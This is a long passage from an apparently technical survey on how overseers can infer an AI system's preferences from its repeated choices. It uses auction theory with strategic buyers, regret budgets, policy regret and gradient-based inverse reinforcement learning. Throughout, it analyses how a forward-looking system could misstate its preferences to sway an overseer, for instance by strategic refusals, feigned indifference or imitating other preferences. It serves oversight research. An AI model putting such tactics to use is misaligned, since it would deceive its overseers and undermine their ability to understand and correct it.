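| Buyer | Horizon in rounds | Refusals before it buys | Price it then pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 1 | 23 | 0.80 |
| $\gamma = 0.95$ | 20 | 40 | 0.67 |
| $\gamma = 0.99$ | 100 | 92 | 0.40 |
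| No discounting | 10,000 | 481 | 0.008 |

The seller loses about 1,310 to the buyer with a 20-round horizon, or 0.13 per round. In general, Amin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of order $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$, so the loss per round approaches zero as $T$ grows if the horizon $T_\gamma$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

An overseer who cares more about accuracy than revenue can use smaller price cuts. With cuts of 0.01% and a 20-round horizon, the buyer refuses roughly 2,250 times before first buying at a price within about 0.2% of its value. An overseer who knows the horizon can also correct the estimate, since the formula lowers every value by the same proportion.

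If the buyer's value changes at random, Amin and colleagues have the seller work in phases. In each phase, the seller runs a long test of every price, then charges the price that did best. Nothing the buyer does after the test affects later prices, so it has no reason to lie then. The test has to be long partly for statistical accuracy and partly to deter lying, because a buyer who wants to distort the result has to give up good purchases throughout the test.

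### Why no seller learns cheaply from a patient buyer

These methods rely on the buyer being less patient than the seller. Amin and colleagues prove that for any pricing algorithm, there is some buyer value at which the seller loses at least $T_\gamma/12$. If the buyer doesn't discount future rounds, the seller loses at least 833 over 10,000 rounds, and the average loss per round doesn't approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

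The proof turns the repeated sales into a one-off sale. It assumes that every buyer, whatever their value, responds to the algorithm as well as they can. In the one-off sale, the buyer announces a value, and the seller works out how a buyer with that value would have behaved in the repeated sales. The seller then picks one of those rounds at random, with probability proportional to its discounted weight, and applies that round's price and the buyer's decision.

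A buyer with value 0.8 can't gain by announcing 0.3 in the one-off sale, because it could also have acted like a buyer with value 0.3 in the repeated sales, and acting on its own value was at least as good. Announcing the true value is therefore optimal in the one-off sale. But such a sale can't collect nearly the full value from every buyer, because if a buyer could get the item for just under 0.3 by announcing 0.3, the buyer with value 0.8 would announce 0.3 too. The seller must therefore lose a substantial amount at some value in the one-off sale, and this loss carries over to the repeated sales, multiplied by the horizon.

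The theorem limits what a seller can earn from a buyer's answers, but the seller can still learn from them. Amin and colleagues give the example of a seller who draws every price at random, whatever the buyer answers. Even a perfectly patient buyer answers honestly, because its answers don't affect later prices, and the seller soon has a good estimate of the buyer's value. But the seller can't use the estimate to set prices, because a buyer who expected this would have answered differently.

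An overseer who only wants to know a system's preferences is in a better position than a seller, provided the system believes its answers won't affect how the overseer treats it later. But most overseers want the information because they intend to act on it.

### Making a refusal expensive

*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that algorithms that only lower the price can't reduce the seller's loss below order $\sqrt{T}$. The paper's better algorithm deters lies with penalty rounds, in which the seller repeats a refused price several times before trying a lower one. A buyer who refuses a good price has to go without the item for those rounds.

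Drutsa shows how to bring the loss down to order $\log\log T$, the same as for a short-sighted buyer. The penalty has to be long enough that the buyer values a payoff in the current round more than the same payoff in every round after the penalty put together. With $r$ rounds at the refused price, this means

$$\gamma^{\,r} < 1-\gamma.$$

The seller needs at least 59 rounds at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and no penalty is long enough without discounting.

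Even then, a refusal doesn't prove that the price was above the buyer's value. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 72 rounds at the refused price, a buyer who last accepted 0.50 and now refuses 0.52 must have a value below about 0.54. The closer the new price is to the last accepted one, the less the buyer's value can exceed the price it refuses.

A refusal can be a lie, so the seller must be willing to try higher prices again later. Binary search never does this, so a buyer who lies early keeps the price below the buyer's true value permanently. Drutsa proves that the seller's loss then grows in proportion to $T$, at least if the algorithm doesn't know the number of rounds in advance. Penalty rounds alone don't prevent this loss.

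With 72 rounds per refusal, Drutsa's bound for the buyer with value 0.8 is about 353 over 10,000 rounds and 389 over a million. The price-cutting algorithm of Amin and colleagues would lose about 15,800 over a million. But Drutsa's seller has to know roughly how patient the buyer is, and the buyer's horizon can't grow with the number of rounds.

### Sellers who can't make promises

So far the seller has announced an algorithm and kept to it. A seller who can't commit in this way sets whatever price is best for it in each round, given what it has learned, and the buyer knows this. Hart and Tirole analysed this case in 1988 for a buyer with two possible values, and Schmidt extended it in 1993 to any finite number of values. As Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014) explain in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, in every equilibrium the seller charges the lowest possible value in all but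 a fixed number of rounds at the end. A buyer who paid more would reveal a high value and face higher prices from then on, so all buyers hold out for the lowest price and the seller learns almost nothing.

A seller's promises about future prices greatly affect how much it earns. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and there are 10,000 rounds. A seller who can commit to all its prices earns 2,500 by charging 1/2 every time. Devanur and colleagues show that a seller who promises only never to raise the price after a purchase earns about 71. A seller who can promise nothing earns a small amount that doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

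These results assume that every buyer looks ahead. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) considers a mix of forward-looking and short-sighted buyers whom the seller can't tell apart. With only two rounds, adding a few short-sighted buyers can lower the seller's revenue further. A refusal becomes a more believable sign of a low value, since it may come from a short-sighted buyer, and forward-looking buyers exploit this by refusing more often.

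Over an unlimited number of rounds, the effect is more favourable. Earlier work predicted an equilibrium in which the seller gives the item away every day, provided the players are fairly patient and the buyer's lowest possible value is zero. That can't be an equilibrium once some buyers are short-sighted, because the seller could charge a little and still sell to them. Patel and colleagues find equilibria in which the seller learns about the buyer and earns a substantial share of what it could earn with full commitment, however rare the short-sighted buyers are. Such equilibria also exist without short-sighted buyers, so we can't tell from theory alone how much an overseer would learn.

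In *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark* (Dawkins, Han and Xu, 2021), a buyer can also commit before trading begins to act exactly like a buyer with different preferences, whatever the seller does. The seller, who knows nothing about the buyer beforehand, can't tell the imitator from a buyer who really has those preferences. No regret budget limits how far the buyer can misrepresent its preferences in this setting.

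In the model, the buyer can purchase goods in any quantity. The buyer does best by imitating someone who wants only one particular bundle, in fixed proportions. If the cost of an extra unit falls or stays constant as output rises, the seller's profit drops to essentially zero. If that cost rises, the price has to cover the most expensive unit to produce, so the seller still profits on the cheaper ones.

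Dawkins and colleagues also prove that finding the best imitation can be computationally intractable when unit costs fall. A wider choice of pricing schemes makes the seller worse off in some cases. A scheme tailored closely to the buyer's apparent preferences is easier for an imitator to exploit.

### What foresight does to a regret budget

A regret budget limits a forward-looking buyer if the buyer stays within it. A buyer with value 0.8 who refuses a price of 0.5 forty times forgoes 12. This counts as regret because the fixed rule "buy at any price up to 0.8" would have earned 12 more on the prices the seller actually showed. A budget of 12 therefore allows at most forty such refusals. More generally, a buyer with budget $F$ who refuses a price $p$ a total of $N$ times must have a value of at most $p + F/N$. With a budget of 12, a buyer who refuses 0.5 a total of 1,200 times must have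 a value of at most 0.51.

An overseer who uses this bound has to repeat each price many times. The buyer that pretended its value was 0.1 refused only five offers and had a regret of about 2.9, so it would have stayed well within a budget of 12. The seller's mistake was to lower the price after a single refusal.

A deeper objection is that a forward-looking system has no reason to keep this kind of regret small. If the seller will cut the price from 0.5 to 0.1 after 1,200 refusals in 10,000 rounds, the refusals cost the buyer 360 and the lower price then saves it 3,520, so the buyer would exceed a regret budget of 12. An overseer who assumes a small budget for a learning algorithm is assuming that it is competent, but for a forward-looking system the overseer must also assume that it isn't trying to influence them.

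The payment algorithm of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which lowers the payment on whatever the system picks, depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose again that a system gets 0.7 from queue A and 0.3 from queue B, but alternates between them for 10,000 rounds. The payments stay within 0.01 of their starting value of 1, and the operator estimates the gap between the queues at about 0.007 instead of 0.4.

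The agent gives up less than 3 units out of about 15,000 by this pretence, because each pick of B restores the payment on A for the next round. But with the payments actually shown, always picking A would have earned about 1,930 more. A regret budget of 500 therefore rules this behaviour out, but an agent with even a slight interest in appearing indifferent would have a reason to exceed the budget.

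### Policy regret

Ordinary regret takes the overseer's terms as given, even though different choices would have led to different terms. *Policy regret* corrects for this. Write $u_t(a \mid h)$ for the payoff of option $a$ in round $t$ if the overseer has seen the history of choices $h$. Then

$$R_{\text{policy}}(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a \mid a,\dots,a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

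The benchmark is what option $a$ would have earned if the system had picked it in every round and the overseer had reacted to those choices.

Suppose a seller charges 0.5 until the buyer has refused forty times, and 0.1 after that. Over 10,000 rounds, the two measures favour opposite behaviour for a buyer who values the item at 0.8.

| Buyer's rule | Payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
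| Buy at any price up to 0.8 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,972 |
| Buy only at prices up to 0.1 | 6,972 | 12 | 0 |

The regret measure also changes what the overseer can infer. If a buyer refuses a price of 0.5 forty times and then buys at 0.1 in every later round, an ordinary regret budget of 12 places its value between about 0.1 and 0.8. If the overseer assumes that the buyer has no policy regret, any value from 0.1 to 1 fits the record, because every such buyer would have waited for the lower price. To learn more, the overseer would need to offer terms under which buyers with different values would choose to act differently even when they plan ahead.

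Low policy regret is harder for a system to achieve because it has to find out how the overseer would have reacted to choices it never made. A seller can also have low policy regret for its own prices and still earn very little. Amin and colleagues note that the buyer's plan to refuse anything above a low price doesn't depend on what the seller does. The seller's policy regret against such a buyer is therefore the same as its ordinary regret, and both can be small.

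### Delaying the use of answers

If the system discounts the future, the overseer can wait before it acts on an answer. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, imagine a third party that withholds each of the system's choices from the overseer for $D$ rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, everything the system could gain after the delay is worth at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ to it now. It won't give up more than that in the current round. To keep this amount below $\varepsilon$, a delay of

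$$D = T_\gamma \ln\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the delay is 153 rounds. A buyer who then refuses a price of 0.5 has a value of at most 0.51.

Haghtalab and colleagues adapt binary search to find a fixed value. The seller tests a price in the middle of the range it still considers possible, then charges a low, safe price until the delay is over. Because the answer may be slightly dishonest, the seller keeps a margin around the price it tested, so each test removes a quarter of the range instead of half. With $\gamma = 0.95$, 17 tests narrow the value to a range of less than 0.01 in about 2,300 rounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this takes about 14,000 rounds, most of them spent waiting.

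The overseer doesn't need to know the discount factor. It can run several searches in parallel, doubling the delay each time, and use the ranges on which the searches with longer delays agree. Only searches whose delay is too short can give wrong answers. In games with more options, a slightly dishonest answer can be more misleading than in a sale, because a system that is nearly indifferent between two options may pick either one, with very different results for the overseer. The overseer's learning method then has to tolerate such errors.

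This depends on the system caring less about later rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that discounting may reflect uncertainty about whether an agent will take part in future rounds. An AI system that expects its operator to replace it soon might therefore discount heavily. But if it cares how the operator treats its successors, its horizon could be so long that no practical delay would be enough.

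### One mechanism for several kinds of buyer

An overseer may not know whether a system looks ahead. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2018) presents a single selling scheme that earns a guaranteed share of the achievable revenue whether or not the buyer looks ahead. In its setting, the buyer's value changes at random every round, and the seller knows its average.

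Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller aims for 80% of the average value, or 0.4. As long as the buyer's accepted bids average at least 0.4, the buyer is in good standing and the seller sells the item for whatever the buyer bids. If the average falls below 0.4, the buyer loses its good standing, and the seller rejects every bid below 0.5 and accepts higher ones only one time in nine. The buyer regains its standing when the seller accepts a bid.

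A short-sighted buyer in good standing bids 0, gets the item free and immediately loses its standing. A buyer who looks even one round ahead keeps its average bid at 0.4, because good standing is worth more to it than a free item. The seller earns about 0.4 per round from any forward-looking buyer and at least 0.025 from a short-sighted one, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed price. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for some distributions of values, no comparable scheme can guarantee both a share $\varepsilon$ of the best fixed-price revenue from short-sighted buyers and more than $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the full value from forward-looking ones.

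Learning buyers divide in the same way. A buyer with low ordinary regret behaves much like a short-sighted one, because whenever it was in good standing, a bid of 0 would also have won the item. A buyer with low policy regret takes into account that bids of 0 would have ended its good standing, so it pays nearly the full average value. In this scheme, a buyer can get low policy regret just by trying each bid for a while and keeping the best one.

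The scheme can help an overseer tell whether a system looks ahead, but it reveals little about the system's preferences. A forward-looking buyer in good standing always gets the item, so its bids only need to keep up the average and need not reflect the item's value to it. *Dynamic First Price Auctions Robust to Heterogeneous Buyers* (2019) extends the approach to several buyers at once and mentions that a buyer's behaviour may change over time, so an overseer who had identified a system as short-sighted would have to keep checking that it still was.

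## When the learning rule is unknown or changes

So far the overseer has known only a regret budget or, at most, a broad fact about the system's learning rule, such as that it is mean-based. An overseer with access to the system's code may know much more, while one without access may have no good reason to trust any budget. The system's preferences may also change while the overseer is still estimating them.

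### Reading utility from each update

An overseer who knows the exact rule doesn't have to wait for the system to settle, because every change in behaviour carries information about utility. Take an agent that uses exponential weights to choose between job queues A and B. After each round, the logarithm of its odds of picking A changes by

$$\ln\frac{p_{t+1}(A)}{p_{t+1}(B)}-\ln\frac{p_t(A)}{p_t(B)}=\eta\,\big[u_t(A)-u_t(B)\big],$$

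where $\eta$ is the step size, another name for the learning rate. Suppose the agent's chance of picking A rises from 50% to 51% after one round without payments. Its log-odds have risen by 0.04, so if the step size is 0.1, the agent prefers A by 0.4. The same update leads to a different answer if the overseer is wrong about the step size or the rule:

| Rule the overseer assumes | Step size it assumes | Gap it infers |
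|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Exponential weights | 0.1 (correct) | 0.4 |
| Exponential weights | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Under gradient ascent, the agent changes its log-odds in proportion to how much a small change would raise its expected payoff. This multiplies each step by $p(1-p)$, which falls from 1/4 at even odds to about 0.05 once the agent picks one queue 95% of the time. An overseer who mistook this rule for exponential weights would interpret the smaller steps as a fading preference, when the agent was becoming more confident.

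More updates under the same terms don't correct the estimate of the step size, because each one reveals only the product of the step size and the gap. The operator can correct the estimate by adding a bonus of known worth to one option. For example, if adding 0.5 to B for one round makes the log-odds fall by 0.01 instead of rising by 0.04, the bonus accounts for the difference of 0.05, so the step size must be 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

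Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar use this approach in games without payments. Their system runs mirror ascent, a family of rules that includes exponential weights. Each update raises the expected payoff while keeping the probabilities close to their previous values, and a function called the regularizer measures closeness. The overseer knows the regularizer and the step sizes. It plays each of its moves repeatedly and uses the updates to infer the system's payoffs against that move. As before, it can recover only the differences in payoff between options.

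The system may add random noise to its updates to hide its payoffs, but the overseer can average the noise out. With two moves, two options and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, the paper's formula requires about 254 rounds per move to estimate every payoff to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The regularizer must also keep every probability above zero, because a probability that has reached zero can't fall further, however bad the option is.

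A step size that is wrong by a constant factor scales every gap equally, as a wrong $\beta$ does. A step size that changes without the overseer noticing can do more harm. In the second game described earlier, the system wants its column to match the overseer's row, so it prefers column 1 whenever the overseer plays row 1 more than half the time. Suppose the step size halves after the overseer has tested row 1 but before it tests row 2. The overseer then infers that matching row 2 is worth only half as much to the system as matching row 1, and that playing row 1 just over a third of the time is enough to make the system pick column 1. It expects to earn about 0.66 per round, but the system picks column 2 and the overseer earns about 0.07. With the correct step sizes, it would have earned almost 0.5.

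Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar also consider an overseer who knows only that each update moves the system towards whichever option would have had the higher payoff in the last round. If both players have two options, the overseer can run a binary search using only the direction of each update, so the step size doesn't matter. The same idea works for bonuses. A mean-based agent with a gap of 0.4 may keep picking A long after the bonus on B passes 0.4, but its probability of picking B starts to rise immediately. The overseer could locate the gap to within 0.01 in seven updates.

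All these methods require the overseer to see the system's probabilities, not just its picks. In the first example, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 from picks alone would take about 40,000 picks between updates. That might be feasible for a system that the operator can copy and run many times before its next update, but not for one that learns after every choice.

### Learners that follow a gradient

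*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) extends this approach to systems whose actions change their situation. Its example is a driver learning a new circuit. An expert driver rarely gets into dangerous situations, so an observer learns little about how bad they are. A learner gets into them and then changes its behaviour to avoid them.

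Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the edge of the track. The learner's policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and each update follows the gradient of its expected reward:

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=\alpha_t\,G_t\,\omega.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the step size, $\omega$ contains the unknown weights, and $G_t$ describes how a small change in each parameter would change the expected total of each feature. The observer uses ordinary least squares to find the weights that best fit all the updates together.

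If the step sizes are unknown, Ramponi and colleagues estimate them along with the weights, alternating between the two. The estimates can show that one update used twice the step size of another, or that the learner cares twice as much about one feature as about another. The overall scale remains unknown, as with $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model.

Watching more updates shrinks only one part of the paper's error bound. The other part shrinks only with more data about each policy, although it made little difference in the experiments. The number of updates is also limited, because a learner stops changing once it reaches its best policy.

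An observer may see only one short run of behaviour before the policy changes again. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore pool several consecutive runs and treat them as if they came from one policy. A neural network represents the reward, so they don't need a list of features, but they do assume that the step size is known and small.

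Pooling runs provides more data but mixes different policies. With runs of 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.9 and about 1,100 candidate policies, the standard bound on the squared error from a single run is 0.2. If the choice probabilities change by at most 0.0001 between runs, pooling 11 runs reduces the bound to about 0.07. If they change ten times as fast, pooling three runs is best, but the bound is no better than for a single run.

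### When the overseer knows only the type of rule

An overseer may know that a system has low swap regret, or that it is mean-based, without knowing the formula for its learning rule. The games with "safety" options in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* show how much this can affect the time the overseer needs.

The overseer has M moves, and the system has two specialised responses to each. One earns the system 1 and the other earns it nothing, but the overseer doesn't know which is which. The overseer earns something only if the system picks the first kind of response, and it earns more for some moves than for others, so it wants to see the system's best response to every move. But for each pair of moves, the system also has a safety option that earns it 2/3 against either.

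Suppose the overseer has played move 1 for 100 rounds and now tests move 2. After $n$ rounds, the best response to move 2 has a total of $n$, while the safety option for the pair has a total of $\tfrac{2}{3}(100+n)$. The best response has the higher total only when $n$ exceeds 200. A mean-based system therefore won't play its best response to move 2 until the overseer has played that move twice as often as move 1. The third move then needs 400 rounds, the fourth 800, and so on.

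Low swap regret prevents this because it compares the safety option with the best response only over the rounds in which the system used the safety option. Suppose the limit on swap regret is 100. While the overseer plays move 1, each use of the safety option earns 1/3 less than the best response to move 1, so the system can use it at most 300 times. Each of these uses earns 2/3 more than the best response to move 2 would have, which gives a surplus of at most 200. After the overseer switches to move 2, each use earns 1/3 less than the best response to move 2, so the surplus and the limit together allow at most 900 more uses. This number depends on the limit, not on how long the overseer played move 1.

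The table compares a mean-based system that always follows its totals with one whose swap regret stays below 100. The first test lasts 100 rounds for the mean-based system.

| Overseer's moves | Rounds needed, mean-based | Rounds needed, low swap regret (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,000 | 249,000 |
| 20 | 105 million | 1.4 million |
| 40 | 110 trillion | 8.8 million |

Brown and his coauthors allow for a less exact mean-based rule and prove that the number of rounds grows at least as fast as $(3/2)^M$. For the low-swap-regret system, the number of rounds grows roughly as $M^3$.

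What an overseer can infer from the same choices therefore depends on the learning rule. If a system uses a safety option for 1,000 straight rounds while the overseer plays move 2, an overseer who trusts the swap-regret limit of 100 can conclude that no other option is better by as much as 1/3. But if the system is mean-based, it may just be following its totals from earlier rounds.

### Advice that may be wrong

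An overseer who doesn't know the learning rule may have a prediction of the system's behavior, perhaps from its developer or another model. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of advice: a simulator that predicts the system's next choice from any history, and an estimate of the system's payoffs.

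A good simulator removes the exponential delay of the previous example. The overseer can give it any history, so each test can start from an empty one instead of having to outweigh all earlier rounds. Handina and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of rounds is enough, including those spent with the simulator. If the overseer loses at most $\delta$ per round by acting on the simulator's answers, it ends up within $\delta$, plus a small error, of its best fixed plan.

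Advice is judged here by how much the overseer earns from following it. Two descriptions of the system count as equally good if they lead to equally profitable plans, even if the preferences they describe differ. Advice can therefore be excellent for a seller and still mislead an overseer who wants to know the system's preferences.

Small errors in the advice can cause large losses. In one of the paper's examples, the system picks column 1 only if the overseer plays row 1 at least two thirds of the time. The overseer earns nothing when it plays row 1. When it plays row 2, it earns 1 if the system picks column 1 and loses 10 if the system picks column 2. The advice is to play row 1 70% of the time, which earns the overseer 0.3 per round on average, slightly less than the best possible 0.33. If the advice had been 65%, the system would have picked column 2 and the overseer would have lost 3.5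 per round on average.

In a game this small, the overseer can check the advice by trying 65% and 75%. If the system's response changes between them, the true threshold must be nearby, and the overseer can safely play 75%. If the response doesn't change, the overseer ignores the advice and runs an ordinary no-regret rule. This works if the system has low regret over short stretches of rounds.

No such safeguard works for all larger games. Handina and colleagues construct a game in which no method can guarantee both nearly the best result when the advice is good and no regret when it is bad, whatever no-regret rule the system uses. The system can steer a cautious overseer away from the moves that would have shown the advice to be right.

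Checking the advice can also take as long as learning without it. If the system has low regret only over stretches of at least $\phi$ rounds, the check can take a number of rounds proportional to the product of $\phi$, the number of moves and the number of responses. With 20 moves, 20 responses and $\phi = 1{,}000$, that is on the order of 400,000 rounds.

The paper's positive result for larger games is weaker. If the overseer knows upper limits on $\phi$ and on the system's regret over such a stretch, it can try the advice, check the results and fall back if necessary. It then does at least as well as it would in some outcome that two ordinary no-regret learners could have reached, and sometimes better. To use unreliable advice safely, the overseer therefore needs a regret budget it can rely on.

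### When the overseer knows nothing about the rule

The hardest case is an overseer who knows everything a system does but nothing about how its preferences lead to its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that such an overseer can't infer preferences at all. They write about human preferences, but the argument applies to any agent. It has five steps:

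1. Behaviour depends on two unknowns, a reward function and a "planner", which is the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the result.
2. Every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Observation alone therefore rules out nothing.
3. The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function.
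4. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. "The agent does this and wants nothing" adds almost nothing to that minimum, and neither does "the agent wants to do exactly what it does".
5. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. An agent that pursues what it wants behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and always chooses what it likes least. The second description is longer only by the instructions for two reversals.

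The second step is a short proof. The fourth and fifth steps depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild restriction.

They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument for this conjecture is informal, but the problem remains without it, because even if the reasonable explanation were simple, its reversal would be about equally simple.

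More data doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer can predict the behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as approximately rational, and that these can't come from observation alone.

### Whether a regret budget is enough

A regret budget is an assumption of this kind because it limits how poorly the planner can perform under the reward function. Suppose an agent picks queue A in all 10,000 rounds without payments, and the operator assumes a regret budget of 210.

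| Explanation | Regret | Does the budget rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers A by 0.4 and chooses well | 0 | No |
| It has no preference and picks A out of habit | 0 | No |
| It wants to do whatever it does in each round | 0 | No |
| It prefers B by 0.4 and always picks the worse queue | 4,000 | Yes |

The budget rules out the reversed explanation, which simplicity couldn't do. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that the two absurd explanations in the second and third rows have no regret, so even a budget of zero doesn't rule them out.

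The payment algorithm can rule out the habit, as explained earlier, but only if the agent values the payments. An agent that wants only to do whatever it does doesn't value them, and it has no regret even if it switches queues each time the payments change. The regret budget alone can't exclude such an agent, so the operator must also assume that the agent's utility for each queue is fixed and that payments add to it at a known rate.

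The budget also needs its own justification. A record of choices can refute a budget if no utilities fit both, but it can't confirm one, because regret depends on the utilities the overseer is trying to find. The best justification is a proof about a known algorithm. Such a proof covers the payoffs the algorithm receives, so it helps only if those are the preferences the overseer wants to learn. A program that keeps a table of weights for job queues has low regret with respect to those weights. If a neural network has learned its own way of making decisions, its code doesn't show which payoffs it is responding to.

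Another possible justification is good performance on tasks with known payoffs but, as with estimates of $\beta$, the system may not pursue its own preferences as competently as it performs those tasks. Commercial success is even weaker evidence, because a developer keeps the systems that score well by the developer's standards, which may have little to do with how well those systems satisfy their own preferences.

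### Preferences that change

Even a well-justified budget doesn't help if the proof that uses it assumes constant preferences. The proof for the payment algorithm makes this assumption, because it compares the overseer's bill with the cost of one fixed set of equalising payments, which must cancel the system's preferences in every round.

Suppose an agent prefers A by 0.4 for 5,000 rounds, with utilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and then prefers B by 0.4 for another 5,000. The equalising payments are 0.8 on A and 1.2 on B in the first half, and the reverse in the second. The best fixed compromise is 1 on each. With these fixed payments, an agent that picked the better queue in each half would earn 1.7 per round instead of the 1.5 that the proof requires. Over 10,000 rounds, the extra 0.2 per round adds 2,000 to the error bound's regret term, as if it were regret. With the regret budget of 500 from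 the earlier example, the bound on the error in the gap rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

If the agent responds to payments immediately, the algorithm estimates a gap of about zero. This is the correct average, but the agent was never indifferent. Any single estimate is off by at least 0.4 in one of the halves.

Without payments, the record can be even more misleading. A mean-based agent builds up a lead of 2,000 for A in the first half. In the second half, the lead shrinks by 0.4 per round and reaches zero only at the end, so the agent picks A in all 10,000 rounds. It earns 5,000, the same as it would have earned by always picking B, so its regret is zero. The overseer sees a steady choice of A and no regret, although the agent preferred B throughout the second half.

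### Regret over every interval

An interval limit, the adaptive limit introduced earlier, would rule this out. In symbols, it requires

$$\max_a\sum_{t=r}^{s}\big[u_t(a)-u_t(a_t)\big]\le F\quad\text{for every } r\le s.$$

If $F$ is 100, the agent can pick A at most 250 times in the second half, because it loses 0.4 with each such pick. Any 1,000 consecutive rounds in that half therefore contain at least 750 picks of B.

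Under the same limit, the payment algorithm also works if the overseer averages the payments separately for each half. Its adjustment rule has low regret over every interval too, so the payments adjust to the new preference. The earlier proof then guarantees that the estimated gap is within about 0.05 of the true gap in the first half and 0.11 in the second.

Whether a system meets an interval limit depends on its learning rule. Brown and his coauthors point out that online gradient descent meets one because old payoffs gradually lose their influence. Standard exponential weights doesn't, although Handina and colleagues mention variants that do. An overseer who replaces an ordinary budget with an interval limit therefore assumes more about the learning rule.

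If the preference drifts steadily, the overseer must choose how many recent rounds to use. Suppose the gap changes by 0.0001 per round and the interval limit is 100. Over the last 1,000 rounds, the system can misstate its average gap by about 0.05 without exceeding the limit, and that average lags behind the current gap by another 0.05. Using 2,000 rounds reduces the first error to 0.025 but raises the second to 0.1, and using 500 does the reverse. The smallest total error is roughly 0.1, and watching for longer doesn't reduce it.

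### Pricing a value that drifts

*Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) works out the best achievable accuracy for a short-sighted buyer whose value changes by at most $\epsilon$ per round. An advertiser's value might drift like this as its daily budget runs down.

A seller who only wants to track the value can use a modified binary search. The seller keeps a range that must contain the value and offers its midpoint as the price. The buyer's answer eliminates half of the range, and the seller then widens what is left by $\epsilon$ at each end, because the value can move by up to $\epsilon$ per round. The width settles at $4\epsilon$, so the midpoint is off by at most $2\epsilon$, or 0.002 if $\epsilon$ is 0.001. No method can do much better, because even a seller who knew the last value exactly couldn't tell whether the next one would be higher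 or lower.

Revenue is harder to protect, because a price just above the value loses the whole sale. The seller therefore charges the lowest price in the range, lets the range widen for a while, and then searches again. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that the lowest possible loss per round is of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if the value can move in the worst way for the seller, and $\epsilon^{2/3}$ if it moves at random with no trend. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, these are about 0.03 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the value is fixed, the loss per round goes to zero.

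Comparing the seller with the best fixed price hides this problem. If the value rises slowly from 0 to 1 and back again, it averages 1/2, but the best fixed price earns only 1/4 per round. A seller with no regret could therefore lose half the available revenue.

A seller who doesn't know $\epsilon$ can start with a very small guess and double it whenever the buyer's answer contradicts it. While the seller charges the lowest price in the range, a refusal shows that the value has dropped further than expected. A rise goes unnoticed because the buyer keeps buying, so the seller has to try a high price in randomly chosen rounds. An overseer who watches a system accept the same terms every day faces the same problem and needs occasional tests to find out whether the system's preference has grown stronger.

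Paes Leme and colleagues also apply their method to buyers who are still learning what an item is worth to them. The method tracks the buyer's current estimate, but it's impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the buyer's preference has changed or the buyer has only learned more about the item's worth to them.

### Restarting after an update

If preferences change only when a developer updates the system, the overseer can discard its old estimate after each update and start again. This avoids averaging over different preferences, but it leaves less data for each estimate. If the system's regret over the $N$ rounds after an update is at most $2\sqrt{N}$, the earlier lower bound implies that no method can guarantee an error below $1/\sqrt{N}$.

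| Updates in 10,000 rounds | Rounds between updates | Minimum error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 0.02 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.1 |

The overseer also has to know when the updates happen. If the agent's preference reverses after round 5,000 but the overseer restarts after round 6,000, the first estimate mixes 5,000 rounds at +0.4 with 1,000 at −0.4. The average is about 0.27, a third below the agent's gap before the update.

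Even if the overseer restarts its record at the right time, the method fails if the system keeps its old totals. The mean-based agent in the earlier example still picks A in every round after round 5,000. An overseer who starts a new record at that point sees 5,000 picks of A and concludes that the agent prefers A, when it now prefers B. The system has to start afresh as well, either because the update clears its memory or because the overseer sends it a new signal, as in the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues for several agents. A system that changes a little after every interaction has no natural restart point, so the overseer has to rely on recent rounds and an interval limit.

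## What is known about the choices of language models

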